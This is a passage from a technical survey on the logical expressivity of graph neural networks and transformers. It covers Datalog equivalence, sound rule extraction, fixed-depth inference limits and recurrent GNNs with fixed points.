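S(x) ← cites(x,y) ∧ cites(x,z) ∧ R(y) ∧ R(z) ∧ y ≠ z.

The 0.2 never matters, which is easier to see in the rules than in the weights. With max aggregation instead of the sum, n can only be 0 or 1, and the program loses its second rule.

The inequality y ≠ z is part of the price of a sum. A max network cannot count, so its program never needs one.

### Why monotonicity matters

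All the weights in the example are non-negative, and ReLU is a non-decreasing function. Adding a fact to the dataset can therefore never lower a value, so T_N(D) ⊆ T_N(D′) whenever D ⊆ D′. Programs without negation have the same property, so a network that lacks it cannot be equivalent to one. This property is therefore the first thing to check.

Monotonicity also makes it possible to test soundness on finitely many datasets, although soundness is defined over infinitely many. To test the first rule for S, we give the network only the rule's body, {R(a), cites(a,b), R(b)}, and it derives S(a) with a value of 1.1. Since x and y may stand for the same paper, we also test {R(a), cites(a,a)}, which again gives 1.1. Every dataset to which the rule applies contains a copy of one of these two, and additional facts cannot undo the conclusion. The second rule would fail this test without its inequality,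 because for y = z = b the dataset {cites(a,b), R(b)} yields only 0.5.

*From monotonic graph neural networks to datalog and back* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2026) describes the property in terms of homomorphisms. A homomorphism from D to D′ maps constants to constants so that every fact of D becomes a fact of D′. It can add facts, rename constants or merge several into one. The conclusions of a monotonic max network still hold after all three changes. A sum network's conclusions still hold after additions and renaming but not after merging. For example, if the two retracted papers that x cites turn out to be one paper, the value drops from 1.0 to 0.5. Rules with inequalities in their bodies behave the same way.

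If h renames the constants one-to-one, then T_N(h(D)) = h(T_N(D)). This holds for every network of this kind, even one with negative weights, because the computation never uses the constants' names. The extracted rules therefore contain no constants, and a network can learn a rule about Dostoevsky only if some predicate in the data singles him out.

### Why unbounded sums add no power

Tena Cucala and colleagues proved in 2023 that a finite program can compute anything that a sum network with non-negative weights can. This holds even though a sum can run over any number of neighbours and grow without limit, while a Datalog rule with five variables involves at most five constants at a time.

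In the example, the output no longer changes once n reaches 2, so the network could add up the two largest contributions and ignore the rest. The general proof finds such a number, which the paper terms the capacity, for every layer, starting from the last:

1. Let α be the threshold, and let β be the smallest natural number with σ(β) ≥ α. An input of β to the activation function is enough for a positive answer.
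2. Let w be the smallest non-zero weight in the layer, and ε the smallest non-zero value that can occur in the vectors of the layer below. Each neighbour that contributes at all contributes at least w·ε.
3. If b is the smallest bias, then ⌈(β − b)/(w·ε)⌉ contributing neighbours always reach β. Further neighbours cannot lower the sum, so the layer can ignore them.
4. For the layer below, (β − b)/w takes over the role of α, since a single value of that size is already enough.

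In the example, β = 1, b = 0, w = 0.2 and ε = 1, so the capacity is 5, although a capacity of 2 would be enough. The second step requires a smallest non-zero value to exist. A layer can produce infinitely many different values, but the proof shows that only finitely many of them lie below any given bound.

Once the capacities are known, a finite search finds the equivalent program. The search covers tree-like rules, whose head is U(x) and whose body edges form a tree that starts at x and is at most L edges deep. Inequalities may appear only between children of the same vertex, and the capacities limit the number of children. The program consists of all such rules that pass the soundness test.

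The search is finite but wasteful. For the example, it allows up to ten children, which gives 8,008 candidate rules even if all children have to be different from each other. Three of these rules (the two for S and the copying rule for R) are enough.

The theorem requires the activation function to grow without bound, which ReLU does and the sigmoid does not. The proof uses this requirement to compute the capacities. An equivalent program also exists for sigmoid units, but the proof is different. The output at x depends only on the tree of paths that leave x, up to depth L, and enlarging the tree never removes a conclusion. By Higman's lemma, any collection of trees that is closed under enlargement has finitely many minimal members, and each of these is the body of one rule. The lemma gives no method for finding them.

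### The exact match for max aggregation

Every monotonic max network is equivalent to a program of tree-like rules without inequalities, and vice versa.

The construction for the second half resembles Hölldobler and Kalinke's translation, but each coordinate of a vector stands for one tree-like formula and is 1 at a vertex exactly when the formula is true there. A ReLU unit with weights of 1 and a bias of 1 − k computes the "and" of k conditions. Conditions on a neighbour are evaluated by taking the maximum over the neighbours, which is 1 if at least one neighbour meets them.

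The published construction has a coordinate for every formula up to the program's depth and width. For ten one-place predicates, one colour, depth 2 and width 2, the bound on its size is 1024²⁴, or about 10⁷². Coordinates for only the formulas that occur in the program's rules would be enough, and their number grows in proportion to the program's size.

Many rules are not tree-like, and networks of this kind cannot compute some of them, such as S(x) ← E(x,y) ∧ E(y,z) ∧ E(z,x). This rule derives S for every vertex of a directed triangle but for no vertex of a directed ring of six. Each vertex in both graphs has exactly one outgoing edge, so if the vertices have no other facts, every layer computes the same vector at all of them.

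The direction of the edges matters as well. The 2026 paper motivates its method with the rule

Recommend(y) ← Author(x,y) ∧ Author(x,z) ∧ Likes(z),

which recommends books by an author of whom the user likes another book. Author-edges run from writers to books, and a vertex receives information only along its outgoing edges, so a book learns nothing about its author. The rule becomes tree-like once someone adds the inverse relation, "written by". Even then, nothing in it requires y and z to differ, so it also recommends the book that the user already likes.

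### Standard networks have no sound rules

The edges in this encoding never change, so the network cannot predict a missing relation between two constants. The usual remedy is to add a vertex for every pair of constants that occur together in some fact, and to store relations such as Author(a,b) in that vertex's vector. Two small auxiliary programs describe this conversion and its reverse, and composing them with the network's program gives an ordinary Datalog program for the whole system. The system can predict a relation between a and b only if they already occur together in some fact in the data.

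*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) examines a version of R-GCN with sum aggregation. R-GCN is a popular architecture whose weights can be positive or negative.

Negative weights can destroy every rule at once. Suppose that in the example each suspect paper that x cites also lowers the value by 0.5. Whatever the body of a rule guarantees, a dataset with enough citations to suspect papers pushes the value below 1, so no rule for S is sound. Morris and colleagues sort the output channels, one for each predicate, by a check on the weights alone:

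- A channel is safe if only non-negative weights can influence it. Its value never falls when facts are added, so the soundness test applies. A finer analysis extends this to some channels whose negative weights cancel out.
- A channel is unbounded if a suitable chain of extra vertices pushes its value down as far as desired. For two layers with ReLU, this happens if (B₂^d · ReLU(B₁^c · y))_p < 0 for some colours c and d and some vector y of zeros and ones. No negation-free rule for the predicate p is then sound.

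They trained two-layer networks on data whose correct rules were known. LogInfer takes an existing knowledge graph, here WN18RR (relations between English words) or FB15K-237 (general facts), applies rules of a chosen form and adds the conclusions. The rules were as simple as R(x,y) → S(x,y) or R(x,y) → R(y,x). R-GCN reached between 92.2% and 99.7% accuracy on six such datasets. On all six, every output channel was unbounded, so no rule was sound.

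This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because a single bad combination of y, c and d is enough for each channel, and a network with 14 relations and four colours has 262,144 combinations. A network trained without restrictions on signs can hardly avoid all the bad ones. Soundness also requires a rule to hold on every possible dataset. The counterexample may need far more edges than any real graph has, so the rule may still hold on all the graphs that the network will ever process. The result rules out a guarantee, so we cannot infer from high accuracy that a network has learned the rules, but it may still follow them on ordinary data.

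### The price of sound rules

Morris and colleagues tried two changes to training. One sets every negative weight to zero after each update, which makes the network fully monotonic (they call it MGCN). The other finds, after each pass through the data, the smallest threshold τ for which more than X% of the output channels behave monotonically, and sets all weights between −τ and τ to zero. They used X = 0, 25 and 50.

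On the six datasets with negation-free rules, the monotonic network was more accurate than R-GCN on five and 0.1 points less accurate on the other. Between 52% and 100% of the rules that had generated the data were sound for the monotonic network.

The price appeared when half of the patterns contained negation, as in R(x,y) ∧ ¬S(y,z) → T(x,y). On the version of WN18RR that mixes this pattern with R(x,y) → S(x,y), the averages over ten runs were:

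| Training | Accuracy | Unbounded channels | Negation-free generating rules that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-GCN | 89.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clamping, X = 0 | 79.5% | 91% | 0% |
| Clamping, X = 25 | 71.1% | 73% | 8% |
| Clamping, X = 50 | 69.6% | 45% | 30% |
| Monotonic | 66.9% | 0% | 52% |

The first step loses almost ten points of accuracy and recovers none of the generating rules. The monotonic network recovers half of them but is only 17 points more accurate than guessing, because it cannot represent exceptions.

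Ordinary benchmarks, which contain no planted rules, showed no such loss. Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 91.9% on NELLv1, from 68.4% to 75.0% on FB237v1 and from 94.0% to 95.2% on WN18RRv1. Part of the gain on NELLv1 came from the choice of decision threshold, and the validation data contained few usable examples for choosing it. The area under the precision–recall curve, which does not depend on a threshold, fell slightly on NELLv1, from 0.080 to 0.074.

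### Scoring functions

Most link predictors compute a vector for each constant instead of using pair vertices. They pass the vectors for a and b to a scoring function and predict R(a,b) if the score reaches a threshold. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025) extended the theory to this design in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*. RESCAL scores two vectors h and t by hᵀM_R t, with a matrix M_R for each relation, and is monotonic if the matrices have no negative entries. TransE scores them by −‖h + r_R − t‖, where h and t have opposite signs, so no choice of r_R makes it monotonic.

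A max network with a monotonic scoring function is equivalent to a program whose rules have the form R(x,y) ← φ(x) ∧ ψ(y), where φ and ψ are tree-like and share no variables. The theorem for sum networks requires a RESCAL-type scoring function and activation functions that grow without bound.

The missing shared variable is a serious limitation. For example, the rule that a parent of a parent is a grandparent might be applied to two unrelated families, a, b, c and a′, b′, c′, where in each family the first member is the parent of the second and the second is the parent of the third. The computation does not use names, so c and c′ have the same vector, and a network that predicts grandparent(a,c) must also predict grandparent(a,c′). The rule can therefore be sound for the network only if absurd rules are sound too. Pair vertices avoid this problem because a and c′ share no vertex, but they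 also cannot connect a with c unless some fact already does.

Monotonic versions still did well on the benchmarks. With max aggregation and the RESCAL scoring function, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 91.0% on fb237v1 and from 91.5% to 95.8% on WN18RRv1, but fell by two to five percentage points on the three LogInfer datasets. With NAM, a small neural network, as the scoring function, accuracy fell by more than 20 points on two of the LogInfer datasets.

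### Negation and averages

Negative weights do not always put a network out of reach of logic. With max aggregation, let the example subtract 0.5 if x cites any suspect paper. The output is then positive exactly when x is retracted, cites a retracted paper and cites no suspect one:

V(x) ← cites(x,z) ∧ S(z).
S(x) ← R(x) ∧ cites(x,y) ∧ R(y) ∧ ¬V(x).

The program must derive the auxiliary predicate V before the second rule can use it, so one application of the operator is no longer enough. Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau prove in *Bridging Max Graph Neural Networks and Datalog with Negation* (2024) that every max network with L layers, whatever its weights and activation function, is equivalent to L + 2 applications of a Datalog program with negation. The first application encodes the data, the next L compute one layer each, and the last applies the threshold.

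The proof uses the fact that each coordinate in each layer can take only finitely many values, because a maximum over finitely many possible values has finitely many possible results. The program has a separate predicate for each of these values. Its rules give the result for each combination of a vertex's own vector and the aggregated vectors, and use negated atoms to require that no neighbour has a larger value. If the network is monotonic, deleting all the negated atoms does not change the final result, because the extra values the rules then derive are all too low. Unfolding the remaining rules gives the negation-free program of the 2023 theorem.

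The program can be far too large to write down. For 14 predicates and four colours, the first layer alone has 2⁷⁰ combinations of input vectors, about 10²¹. Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau therefore extract only the rules needed for a given prediction.

Sums with negative weights can express conditions that no such program can. In the earlier example with sum aggregation, a paper that is not retracted becomes suspect if the retracted papers it cites outnumber the suspect ones by at least two. This condition compares two counts of unlimited size, which no formula of first-order logic can do.

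Mean aggregation has the same effect even without negative weights. Morris and Horrocks (2025) point out in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* that a network with mean aggregation, weight 1 and threshold ½ tests whether at least half of the neighbours have a property, which first-order logic cannot express either. They also determine which monotonic rules can be sound for such networks. Every such rule reduces to one that mentions only the facts about x itself and whether x has an outgoing edge of some colour. Conditions on a neighbour's facts drop out because adding many neighbours without any facts brings that neighbour's contribution to the average close to zero.

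With mean aggregation, a retracted paper in the example that is not yet suspect becomes suspect if at least 80% of the papers it cites are retracted. The most demanding rule of the permitted form, S(x) ← R(x) ∧ S(x) ∧ cites(x,y), scores only 0.8 in the soundness test, so S has no sound monotonic rule although the network predicts it. It is sound to infer that x is suspect if x is retracted, cites at least one paper, and all the papers it cites are retracted. Morris and Horrocks define a fragment of first-order logic that contains a sound rule for every prediction of these networks.

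### Do sound rules explain a prediction?

Sound rules have a strong claim to be called explanations in one respect, because they guarantee what the network predicts. If a sound rule's body is true in the data, the network must predict its head, and it would do the same for any other constants that satisfy the body. Many popular explanation methods offer no such guarantee. Earlier rule-learning systems, such as Neural-LP and DRUM, return rules that are sometimes inconsistent with their own models' predictions.

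However, a sound rule does not always give the reason for the prediction. The rule S(x) ← S(x) ∧ R(x) ∧ cites(x,y) ∧ R(y) is sound for the first example network, but its first condition is irrelevant. Adding irrelevant conditions to any sound rule produces many more sound rules. In published counts, the monotonic networks of 2024 had 31, 17 and 24 sound rules with one body atom on the three WN18RR datasets without negation, and 3,095, 1,671 and 2,348 with two. That is about a hundred longer rules for each short one on each dataset, which suggests that nearly all the longer rules are short ones with a superfluous condition.

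A large number of sound rules can be a bad sign. In the 2025 experiments, 970 of the 980 possible rules with one body atom were sound for the monotonic network with NAM on nellv1. The network found every true link in the test set, but barely half of its positive predictions were correct, because it predicted almost everything. Morris and Horrocks likewise found nonsensical sound rules in networks that did well on the test data. Such rules are useful for finding a network's faults because they describe its behaviour accurately even though they are wrong about the world.

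The other difficulty is that the rules can be very long. For a two-layer max network with 14 relations, 28 hidden channels and four colours, the equivalence theorem allows rules with up to 25,313 variables. Rules for single predictions can be much shorter. The 2026 algorithm computes one sound rule that derives a given fact from a given dataset, and Tena Cucala and colleagues report that it quickly finds short, simple rules. For several of their trained networks, an optimised search also extracted a complete equivalent program. The networks' accuracy was comparable to or better than that of other leading methods.

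Sound rules can explain individual predictions, but only a complete program can explain why the network did not predict something, since a missing prediction means that every rule failed. Such sound rules also cannot be extracted from an unrestricted R-GCN. Someone who has already deployed one would have to train a monotonic network to replace it, and the new network may make different predictions.

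## How many inference steps a network of fixed depth can perform

The equivalence theorems for graph neural networks concern a bounded number of applications of T_P, often only one. A program's meaning, however, is a fixed point of T_P, which can take many applications to reach. That number depends on the program and the facts, but a network without feedback has a fixed number of layers.

### Long derivations and short cuts

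The exact translation of Hölldobler and Kalinke computes one inference step with a hidden layer and an output layer. Stacking k copies gives a feed-forward network that computes k steps. For the chain A₂ ← A₁, A₃ ← A₂, …, Aₙ ← Aₙ₋₁, the fixed point takes n − 1 steps to reach from {A₁} if the given facts stay true. Ten copies derive atoms only up to A₁₁, however long the chain is.

Extra rules can shorten the derivation. The rule A₃ ← A₁ follows from the first two rules, so adding it changes no final conclusion, and the same holds for every rule that jumps forward along the chain. For 1,024 atoms, the options include:

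| Rules in the program | Number of rules | Steps from {A₁} |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps of length 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Jumps of length 1, 2, 4, …, 512 | 9,217 | 10 |
| Jumps of every length | 523,776 | 1 |

The three programs have the same least model for every choice of given facts, but their consequence operators differ. One step of the third program's operator yields the fixed point of the first program's operator.

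Derivations are harder to shorten when rules have several body atoms. Suppose each derived atom has two rules with two body atoms each, no atom occurs in two bodies, and five such levels lead from the given facts to the top atom. The program has 682 rules and derives the top atom in five steps. To derive it in one step, a program without negation needs a separate rule for every minimal set of facts that suffices. That takes 2³¹ rules, about two billion, each with 32 body atoms.

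### No short cut for every program

Propositional Horn inference is the problem of deciding whether an atom follows from a definite program without variables. An ordinary computer can solve it in time proportional to the program's size. The problem is also P-complete, which means every problem solvable in polynomial time can be translated into it using only logarithmic memory.

The translation turns a computation into a program with one atom for each fact of the form "memory cell j holds symbol s at time t". A cell's next content depends only on its current content and that of its two neighbours, so each update can be written as rules with three body atoms. The derivation has as many steps as the computation. A method that shortened all derivations would therefore speed up all sequential computations.

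NC is the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in parallel in time bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input size. Most complexity theorists believe that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, is larger than NC, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no systematically constructed family of networks with polynomially many units can do Horn inference for programs of every size, whether the depth is fixed or grows with the logarithm of the program size. The single chain is not one of the hard cases, because finding paths in a graph is in NC.

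This argument concerns the hardest programs as their size grows without limit, so it does not rule out a shallow network that handles every program with 30 atoms. Typical programs may also need only short derivations. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) reports that in randomly generated programs, the number of provable atoms fell exponentially with the length of their shortest derivation. This was also true when every program had exactly 30 atoms, 30 rules and 3 facts. But programs that people write are not random, and a recursive program run on a long list needs a long derivation.

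Graph networks have a simpler limit that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. After L layers, a vertex's value depends only on vertices at most L edges away, so no choice of weights lets an L-layer network find a path of L + 1 edges.

### Transformers that read the rules

A transformer represents each word or symbol of a text by a vector. In each layer, attention lets every position collect information from all the others, however far away they are, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. If the rules are part of the text, the same weights must work for every program, whereas the exact translation builds a new network for each program.

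Merrill and Sabharwal prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the problems that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. They assume that the number of bits in each value grows at most logarithmically with the length of the input, which covers the fixed number formats of real computers. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision than is used in practice. Since TC⁰ lies inside NC, a transformer of fixed depth that answers without generating intermediate steps cannot solve every Horn problem unless P = NC.

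Within its depth, however, a transformer can apply T_P exactly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, constructed weights for BERT, a transformer published in 2018, that do so for programs whose rules have one to three body atoms:

1. The first layer gathers each rule at one position. It stores a vector for each body atom and for the head, together with a truth value for each.
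2. Attention compares each body atom with the heads of all rules and copies the truth value of the best match. A true head scores higher than a false one with the same atom, so one successful rule is enough. This is the "or" of the exact translation.
3. The copied values a, b and c are at least 0.8 for true atoms and at most 0.2 for false ones. The feed-forward part sets the rule's head to

10 · [ReLU(a + b + c − 2.3) − ReLU(a + b + c − 2.4)].

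If all three atoms are true, the sum is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. If one is false, the sum is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. The construction pads shorter bodies with an atom that is always true, and a fact is a rule whose body consists only of such atoms. Every layer after the first applies T_P once, with the same weights. With n layers the construction handles derivations of up to n − 2 steps, and the 12-layer version solved every test problem with up to ten steps.

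### Learning the procedure from examples

Training may not find such weights. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on problems with 5 to 30 atoms and derivations of up to six steps, which they generated by two methods. The first method drew rules and facts at random and then computed the answer. The second chose which atoms should be true and then drew rules that agreed with this choice. A model trained on problems from the first method correctly answered 95.5% of the six-step problems from that method, but only 57.3% of those from the second. A model trained on problems from the second method scored 99.0% on problems from that method and 69.2% on problems from the first.

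The models had relied partly on statistical cues. Adding rules to a definite program can only add conclusions, so problems with many rules more often have the answer "true". With the first generator, 92.7% of the problems with 80 rules had this answer. Balancing the training data for this one cue raised the 57.3% to 68.1%. Removing several cues at once was much harder, because balanced examples became very rare.

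That was the situation in 2022. Vompa and Tammet changed the training and obtained much better results on the same kinds of problems. They trained small transformers from scratch, starting with 8 layers and about 2.2 million weights, and made three main changes:

- They paired problems with almost the same statistics but opposite answers. Across the combined data, the correlation between the number of rules and the answer fell from 0.277 to 0.019.
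- They let every position in the problem attend to every other. In a standard language model, a position sees only what precedes it, so a rule cannot use a fact stated later.
- They trained each model both to answer at once and to write out a derivation before answering. Neither output could see the other.

The models trained on problems from the first generator, with at most 30 atoms and six steps. For an atom that does not follow, the step count is the number of rounds until nothing new appears. On problems of the second kind with at most 30 atoms, the models answered the following percentages correctly:

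| Layers | Up to 6 steps, at once | Up to 6 steps, written out | 7 to 12 steps, at once | 7 to 12 steps, written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

Depth mattered more than width. An 8-layer model with 16 attention heads has about as many weights as the 128-layer model with 4, but it reached only 90.6% in the first column. One layer per step would be enough in principle, but the trained models needed 48 layers for their immediate answers to stay within one percentage point of the written ones at every length up to six.

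To find out which procedure an 8-layer model uses, Vompa and Tammet checked at which layer the correct answer became readable. When every rule had one body atom, the answer to a problem with δ steps was readable from about layer log₂ δ on, as expected if the model combined rules into longer jumps. When every rule had three body atoms, the answer was readable only from about layer δ on, as expected from step-by-step inference. This fits the analysis of short cuts, but being able to read an answer at a layer does not establish how the model computes it. They suspect a mixture of the two procedures, since neither explains why so many layers were necessary.

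### What written steps change

A language model runs through all its layers for each token (a word or symbol) it produces. If it writes out the derivation, the text stores the atoms derived so far, and each new step only has to apply a rule whose body those atoms make true. The number of layers the computation passes through then grows with the length of the derivation, so the limit for fixed depth no longer applies.

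Even when it wrote out its steps, the 8-layer model sometimes derived atoms that did not follow and sometimes missed ones that did. On problems of the second kind with up to 60 atoms and 7 to 12 steps, it answered only 60.8% correctly with written steps. Writing out the steps did not always improve accuracy. On problems from the training generator with the same limits, the 128-layer model scored 88.9% when it answered directly and 81.0% when it wrote out the steps.

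Training on written derivations also helped the models learn to answer immediately. When models were trained without derivations, their immediate answers to problems of up to six steps were 65.6% correct with 8 layers, 53.9% with 16 and 61.6% with 32, so adding layers did not improve accuracy.

Vompa and Tammet also tested open-weight language models with about 30 billion weights, without further training. When the models had to answer immediately, they did no better than guessing on problems of the second kind that needed two or more steps. Qwen 3, released in 2025, answered more than 90% correctly when it wrote out its steps. The weak results therefore show only what a model can do in a single pass, and models that write out their reasoning before answering are not limited to one.

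### Repeating one layer

A transformer can also apply the same layer repeatedly, as a recurrent network does. Vompa and Tammet compared one layer applied eight times with eight different layers, including the feed-forward part in both. On problems of the second kind with up to six steps, the repeated layer scored 95.9% and the separate layers 89.1%. For 7 to 12 steps, both scored 63.4%. They always repeated the layer eight times, so it had no more steps available than the separate layers.

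Recurrent graph neural networks remove this limit by repeating their update until the values converge. The standard example is reachability, where a network should mark every vertex from which some path leads to a red vertex. Red vertices start at 1 and all others at 0. In each round a vertex adds its own value to the largest value among its successors and cuts the sum off at 1. The update computes one step of the program

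mark(x) ← red(x).
mark(x) ← edge(x,y) ∧ mark(y).

while keeping existing marks. Three layers find red vertices at most three edges away. The recurrent network finds them at any distance, and in a graph with n vertices it needs at most n − 1 rounds.

Bonet (2026), in *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Set-Based Aggregation*, determines exactly which properties a certain class of such networks can compute. Set-based aggregation means that a vertex can tell which values occur among its successors but not how often, as with a maximum. The matching logic is part of the modal μ-calculus, in which ◇φ means that some successor satisfies φ and □φ that every successor does. The formula μX.φ stands for the least fixed point of φ and νX.φ for the greatest. Reachability is

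μX.(red ∨ ◇X).

The networks in Bonet's class compute precisely the Boolean combinations of two kinds of property. Properties of the first kind, such as reachability, use least fixed points and ◇. In Datalog terms, they are the least models of recursive programs with tree-like rules and one-argument derived predicates. Properties of the second kind are negations of the first, such as "no path leads to a red vertex", and use greatest fixed points and □. Translations exist from networks to formulas and from formulas to networks. For example, a network with two numbers per vertex can find the vertices that can reach a red vertex but not a green one by running two reachability computations side by side.

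Bonet tested the translations on 13 properties and 9,960 graph-vertex pairs and found no discrepancies. The networks came from formulas, so the test does not measure how often training produces networks of this class.

A network can have a loop without computing anything recursive. One of Bonet's examples passes through infinitely many intermediate values as it converges, but its result depends only on vertices at most two edges away.

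### What a converging network cannot find out

Problems arise when one fixed point depends on the final value of another. Suppose a network should mark every vertex that can reach a vertex with no route to red. In the first rounds, information about the red vertices has not yet spread, so many vertices seem to have no route to red and are marked. If two of them lie on a cycle, each mark sustains the other even after the routes to red have been found. The program s, p ← ¬s, p ← p failed in the same way, because its network kept p true after s had become true.

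Bonet proves that no network with finitely many possible end values can compute whether an infinite path starts at a vertex, the property expressed by the formula νY.◇Y. The proof compares a long path with a single vertex that has an edge to itself, where all vertices have the same type. It uses a simplified run that leads to the same end values. The last vertex of the path has no successor and keeps its starting value t₀. The vertex before it settles on t₁, the one before that on t₂, and so on. The looped vertex takes these same values one after another in time. Since its run converges and only finitely many values are available, the sequence stops changing at some t_K. The first vertex of any path with at least K edges therefore ends with the same value as the looped vertex, although an infinite path starts only at the looped vertex.

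### Stopping conditions and number formats

Bonet's class requires the values to converge on every graph to limits from a finite set, with each limit depending only on the vertex's type and its successors' limits. The simplified run must also reach the same limits and never move down in a fixed order of the values. For networks that take the maximum, some of these requirements can be checked from the weights. Let A be the matrix for a vertex's own value and B the matrix for its successors' values. If the largest row sum of absolute values in A plus the largest in B is below 1, the update is a contraction and the network converges. The network belongs to the class if all entries of A and B are non-negative whole numbers, the activation cuts values off at 0 and 1, and the starting values are whole numbers that the update of a vertex without successors does not lower. The reachability network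 meets this second test.

Other theorems cover networks that count neighbours. Bonet compares results by Bollen and colleagues, Bollen and Vansummeren, Ahvonen and colleagues, and Rosenbluth and Grohe, which rest on different assumptions:

| Result | When the output counts | Numbers | What the networks compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonet | when all values converge, possibly only in the limit | real, with finitely many limits | Boolean combinations of reachability-type properties |
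| Bollen and colleagues | when a separate halting output switches on | counters that grow with the graph | at least the μ-calculus with counting |
| Bollen and Vansummeren | when all values have stopped changing | counters that grow with the graph | at least the μ-calculus with counting, on undirected graphs |
| Ahvonen and colleagues | as soon as a vertex reaches an accepting state | real or floating-point | with reals, a logic with infinitely long formulas; with floating-point numbers, a rule-based logic |
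| Rosenbluth and Grohe | when a completion bit switches on | weights of finite precision, with the graph's size as an input | every computable property of vertices that depends only on what repeated exchange with neighbours can reveal |

The halting output and the growing counters both signal that an inner computation has finished, and Bonet's networks have no such signal. On a real computer, a counter of fixed size eventually overflows, so the results that rely on growing counters describe idealised networks. The drawback of Ahvonen and colleagues' condition is that a vertex that has not accepted after a million rounds may still do so later, and in general no finite run determines whether it will.

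The reachability network uses only the values 0 and 1, which every number format stores exactly, so it computes the least fixed point without rounding error. Bonet's example with infinitely many intermediate values has limits such as 1/3, which binary floating-point numbers can only approximate.
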